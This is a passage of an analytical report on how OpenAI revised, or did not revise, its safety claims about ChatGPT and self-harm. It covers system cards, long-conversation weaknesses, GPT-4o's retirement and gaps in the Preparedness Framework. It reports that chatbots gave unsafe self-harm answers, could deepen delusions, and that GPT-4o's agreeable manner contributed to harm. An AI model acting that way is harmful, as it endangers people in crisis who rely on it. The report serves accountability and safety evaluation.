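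Both results can therefore be right about GPT-5.4. It seldom wrote anything OpenAI prohibits, even in long conversations, but it became less likely to steer people away from danger as conversations grew longer. OpenAI did not design its not_unsafe score to measure that change. The finding needs to be repeated with chats from more than six people and with the models ChatGPT runs on today.

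## How far did OpenAI revise its earlier safety claims?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT much more than it changed its earlier claims about ChatGPT's safety. It admitted the weakness in long conversations, built new tests and rescored a model it had already released. But it does not appear to have amended the document that gives GPT-4o a perfect score for self-harm, or to have said what self-harm test result would stop it from releasing a model. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT almost six months after the admission, citing low usage and better successors.

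### The argument behind the system cards

In industries such as nuclear power, companies often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI does not appear to have published one for GPT-4o. The closest thing is the 2024 system card, which OpenAI presented as an "end-to-end safety assessment". For self-harm, the argument implied by the card goes like this:

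1. GPT-4o almost never gives unsafe answers about self-harm in OpenAI's tests.
2. The tests represent the way people really use ChatGPT.
3. Therefore, GPT-4o almost never gives unsafe answers about self-harm in real use.

The evidence for the first premise looked as strong as it could be. An appendix to the web version of the system card lists a separate score for self-harm, and GPT-4o scored a perfect 1 in both text and voice.

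In the card, OpenAI did not defend the second premise, and it questioned whether the premise held for voice. Many voice tests used written prompts read aloud by software, and OpenAI wondered how closely these matched what users would really say. It listed intonation, background noise and cross-talk as differences that could change the model's behaviour in practice. It did not list conversation length, which is another such difference.

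OpenAI's August 2025 admission undercuts the second premise. If safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, results from short exchanges cover only part of real use. People who write safety cases call such a finding a defeater, meaning a fact or doubt that removes the support for a claim without necessarily showing that the claim is false. GPT-4o may have been safe in most long conversations, but its perfect score was no longer a good reason to think so.

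The score was weaker evidence than it looked, even if conversation length had no effect. When a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI did not say in the card how many self-harm prompts it used. If it used 300, the true rate could be as high as about 1% per answer, and the chance of at least one failure would grow over a long conversation.

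To respond fully to the evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations, OpenAI would need to state the limit, change its tests, rescore released models, correct the document that made the original claims, restrict or withdraw the product, and say what result would count as failure.

### Stating the limit

OpenAI stated the limit clearly in its August post, though without numbers. Nineteen days earlier, it had conceded a related weakness in the GPT-5 card, writing that training a model mainly to refuse can make it brittle when a prompt hides the user's intent. Its newer method, safe completions, trains the model to judge whether its answer is safe instead of whether the request is acceptable. OpenAI's examples came from biology and cybersecurity, but the weakness could also matter when someone in despair gives an innocent reason for a dangerous question. OpenAI did not make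 that connection in the card.

OpenAI did not repeat the warning about length as plainly in later system cards. In the October 2025 addendum, it compared two versions of GPT-5 Instant without mentioning length. In the GPT-5.1 card, it described its test conversations as typically very long, which is a detail about the test rather than about a weakness in the model.

The cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking come closest to a warning. In them, OpenAI explained that its simulated conversations help find problems that "may only emerge over the course of long exchanges". OpenAI did not mention in that sentence that it had already found such a problem, which it had described in its August post.

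### New tests and new scores

OpenAI also changed its tests, but some of the changes cannot be a response to the admission. It had announced on 7 August that it would drop the saturated test set, and the harder Production Benchmarks are older than that. The tests on delusions and emotional reliance that OpenAI published in October were probably also under way by the time of the admission, because it had written in the GPT-5 card that it was working on measurements in those areas.

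The set of challenging long conversations from October 2025 and the simulated conversations from March 2026 are better evidence that OpenAI changed course. Both address conversation length directly, so they could help restore the second premise for newer models.

Rescoring a released model is more uncomfortable, because it can show that people have been using a worse model than the company thought. For the October addendum, OpenAI ran the new tests on the August version of GPT-5 Instant, marked the scores as retrospective, and reported that the model had done badly on mental health. The low score also made the October update look more impressive, but OpenAI could have published only the new model's score.

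The addendum has no scores for GPT-4o, which subscribers could still choose at the time. Clinicians had rated GPT-4o's answers for the accompanying blog post, so OpenAI knew how often they found those answers undesirable, but it published only the newer model's percentage improvement over GPT-4o.

### The original card

On 22 August 2026, two years after publication, the web version of the GPT-4o card still had its original date and no note of any amendment. It listed the perfect self-harm score and mentioned neither the August 2025 admission nor the much lower score in the GPT-5 card.

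One figure in the card also differs between copies. GPT-4o's text score is 0.99 in the web version's main safety table and 0.95 in another copy. OpenAI may have updated the results without marking the change, but the web version includes no explanation.

OpenAI has amended other cards. The GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, has a change log with entries from three days that month. OpenAI corrected health scores after finding that it had set up a test wrongly, and removed a chart it thought might cause confusion. It also expanded the stated limitations of its tests of whether the model follows its intended goals and rules, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That caveat would apply equally to GPT-4o's perfect score. OpenAI also updated a section of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card seven weeks after publishing it.

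The score in the older system card no longer supports the conclusion that readers would naturally draw from it. Leaving the card unchanged is reasonable in one sense, since GPT-4o did get that score on that test and a system card describes a model at the time of release. But a short note linking to the later results would have solved the problem without changing any figures.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

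OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o again after the admission on 26 August 2025. In September it began routing some sensitive messages to other models, but subscribers could still choose GPT-4o until 13 February 2026, 171 days after the admission.

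In its retirement notice of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) wrote that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the personality and creative support that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users the next month, so 0.1% could be as many as 900,000 people. Usage is also a poor measure of the remaining risk, because people who still chose GPT-4o for its warmth may have included many of those most attached to it.

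OpenAI did not mention safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that safety had played a central role. According to the report, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. If so, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o partly because of safety doubts it did not share with the public. Either way, the withdrawal protected ChatGPT's users but did not correct the earlier claim.

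The retirement also applied only to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o remained available through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. Those products do not automatically have ChatGPT's router, parental controls or safety summaries, so a developer choosing a model for a companion app could still have had reason to read the GPT-4o card.

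### What would count as failure?

OpenAI sets release rules in advance for some dangers. When it released GPT-4o, its rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower in each of four categories, which were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy.

OpenAI's system cards contain no comparable rule for self-harm or mental health. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 Instant on mental health and emotional reliance, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company planned to measure real use after launch and then decide whether further steps were needed, such as routing to safer models.

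OpenAI came closer to a rule in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, where it wrote that "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories would lead it to investigate further and assess the model more cautiously. It did not say how much deterioration would trigger this, and it could investigate a model and still release it. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it wrote that it tests models without their outer safeguards to ensure that their behaviour meets "our safety bar", but again gave no figure.

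OpenAI treated cyberattacks very differently in the same card. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. OpenAI's rules required safeguards even for internal use, and the company paused internal work that did not yet comply.

The rules for cyberattacks come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers risks of severe harm, defined by OpenAI as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A second list, of risks that need more study, includes nuclear threats and models that undermine their own safeguards, but neither list includes mental health.

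Harm to people in crisis would be hard to add to the risks OpenAI tracks, because its criteria suit a single catastrophe much better. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm to people in crisis could add up to thousands of cases, but gradually and across many separate conversations, and suicide and delusions existed long before chatbots.

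OpenAI notes in the framework that its other safety measures address many smaller harms. But a worse result on a self-harm test does not trigger the framework's rule that a model must be held back until its safeguards are sufficient. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the framework applies only to specific, named dangers that OpenAI can measure. Such a framework can miss emotional distress, which OpenAI found hard to measure.

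OpenAI dropped persuasion, the category closest to a chatbot's influence on its user, from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, four months before the admission. It now handles persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Testing for persuasion would probably not have revealed the problem anyway, because OpenAI's test of GPT-4o measured whether the model's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's political opinions, not whether it could deepen a delusion over several weeks.

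The Preparedness Framework has kept its central role. In a May 2026 document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Altman's statement of 14 October 2025

Seven weeks after the admission, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had been "able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore safely relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. In the same statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he promised erotica for verified adults from around December.

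The public had little evidence to check the claim. OpenAI had launched parental controls, begun routing sensitive messages and updated GPT-5 Instant, but it had not published test results for the update. Its only figure for mental health emergencies was the relative improvement it had claimed for GPT-5 in August, and it had given no figure for long conversations. Keegan pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that OpenAI had announced its 120-day plan little more than a month earlier.

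OpenAI published its evidence 13 days after the statement. Clinicians found that the updated model still gave about half to three-fifths as many undesired answers as GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

The fairness of Altman's claim depends partly on the word "mitigate". Keegan's headline uses "fixed", which is stronger than what Altman wrote. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and the October results support him in that sense. But he was using the claim to justify relaxing restrictions, and the remaining risk matters more to that decision than the size of the reduction.

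The results also came from the restricted version of ChatGPT. Altman wanted a new version that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o", but GPT-4o's agreeable manner had been part of the problem, so a model with more of that manner needed its own tests. On 12 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. The model scored slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance, which suggests that it kept most but not all of the October improvement. An early trial with real users also pointed to a decline on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence.

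By late December, Altman was describing the problem as one that could grow. While OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness, he wrote that the impact of models on mental health was "something we saw a preview of in 2025", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*. The word "preview" is hard to reconcile with the confidence of his October statement. Rogelberg (2025) reported that the job would pay $555,000 a year and include reducing harm to users' mental health. It appears to cover a kind of harm that the Preparedness Framework leaves out.

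### Cosmetic changes or continuous improvement?

OpenAI's responses differed from claim to claim.

| Earlier claim | Later finding | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o has a perfect self-harm score (August 2024) | GPT-4o does much worse on harder, multi-turn tests (August 2025) | Published the new score, left the old card unamended and later removed the model from ChatGPT |
| GPT-5 responds better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies (August 2025) | The August version of GPT-5 Instant does badly on a new mental health test (October 2025) | Retrained the model and published both scores |
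| OpenAI has mitigated the serious mental health issues (October 2025) | Some new default models give more unsafe answers about self-harm than their predecessors (March and August 2026) | Reported the declines and released the models |
| ChatGPT is over 95% reliable in long conversations (October 2025) | ChatGPT still misses danger that is clear only from earlier messages (May 2026) | Retrained ChatGPT and introduced safety summaries |

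Critics doubted OpenAI's sincerity from the start. Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) appeared on the same day as the admission but responded to promises OpenAI had made earlier that month. The article said these might be a public relations ploy or a legal manoeuvre to cover earlier inaction. It argued that OpenAI had begun as a non-profit devoted to safety, become driven by profit, and released ChatGPT in 2022 without enough testing. The London newspaper City AM called the October update "an illusion of care" in its article *ChatGPT*.

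The Psychiatric Times article predicted that OpenAI would make improvements out of self-interest as long as bad publicity and lawsuits kept up the pressure, and considered this acceptable if it protected patients. OpenAI's record since then is consistent with that prediction but doesn't establish the company's motives. OpenAI was working on measures of distress before the Raines sued, and it made its largest changes afterwards.

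OpenAI presents its work as continuous improvement. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), the company wrote that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". It pointed to its new simulated conversations and its plans for trusted contacts. It also reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gave no number.

OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after releasing it. When a company replaces models this quickly, improving the tests for the next model may protect more people than correcting the last model's system card.

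"Cosmetic" is therefore too harsh a word for the changes to ChatGPT itself. The clinicians' ratings improved, though those clinicians worked with OpenAI, and the company published several results unfavorable to its own models. The criticism is fairer for OpenAI's public claims. Altman announced success before the evidence was available, and OpenAI left the perfect score in the GPT-4o card without a caveat.

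A promise of continuous improvement also commits a company only to making its models safer over time, whereas a safety case has to show that a model is safe enough. A company can improve its models over several years and still release one that is less safe than its predecessor, as OpenAI did on self-harm in March and August 2026. OpenAI disclosed both declines, but it had never published a minimum standard, so nobody outside the company could tell whether either model had fallen below one.
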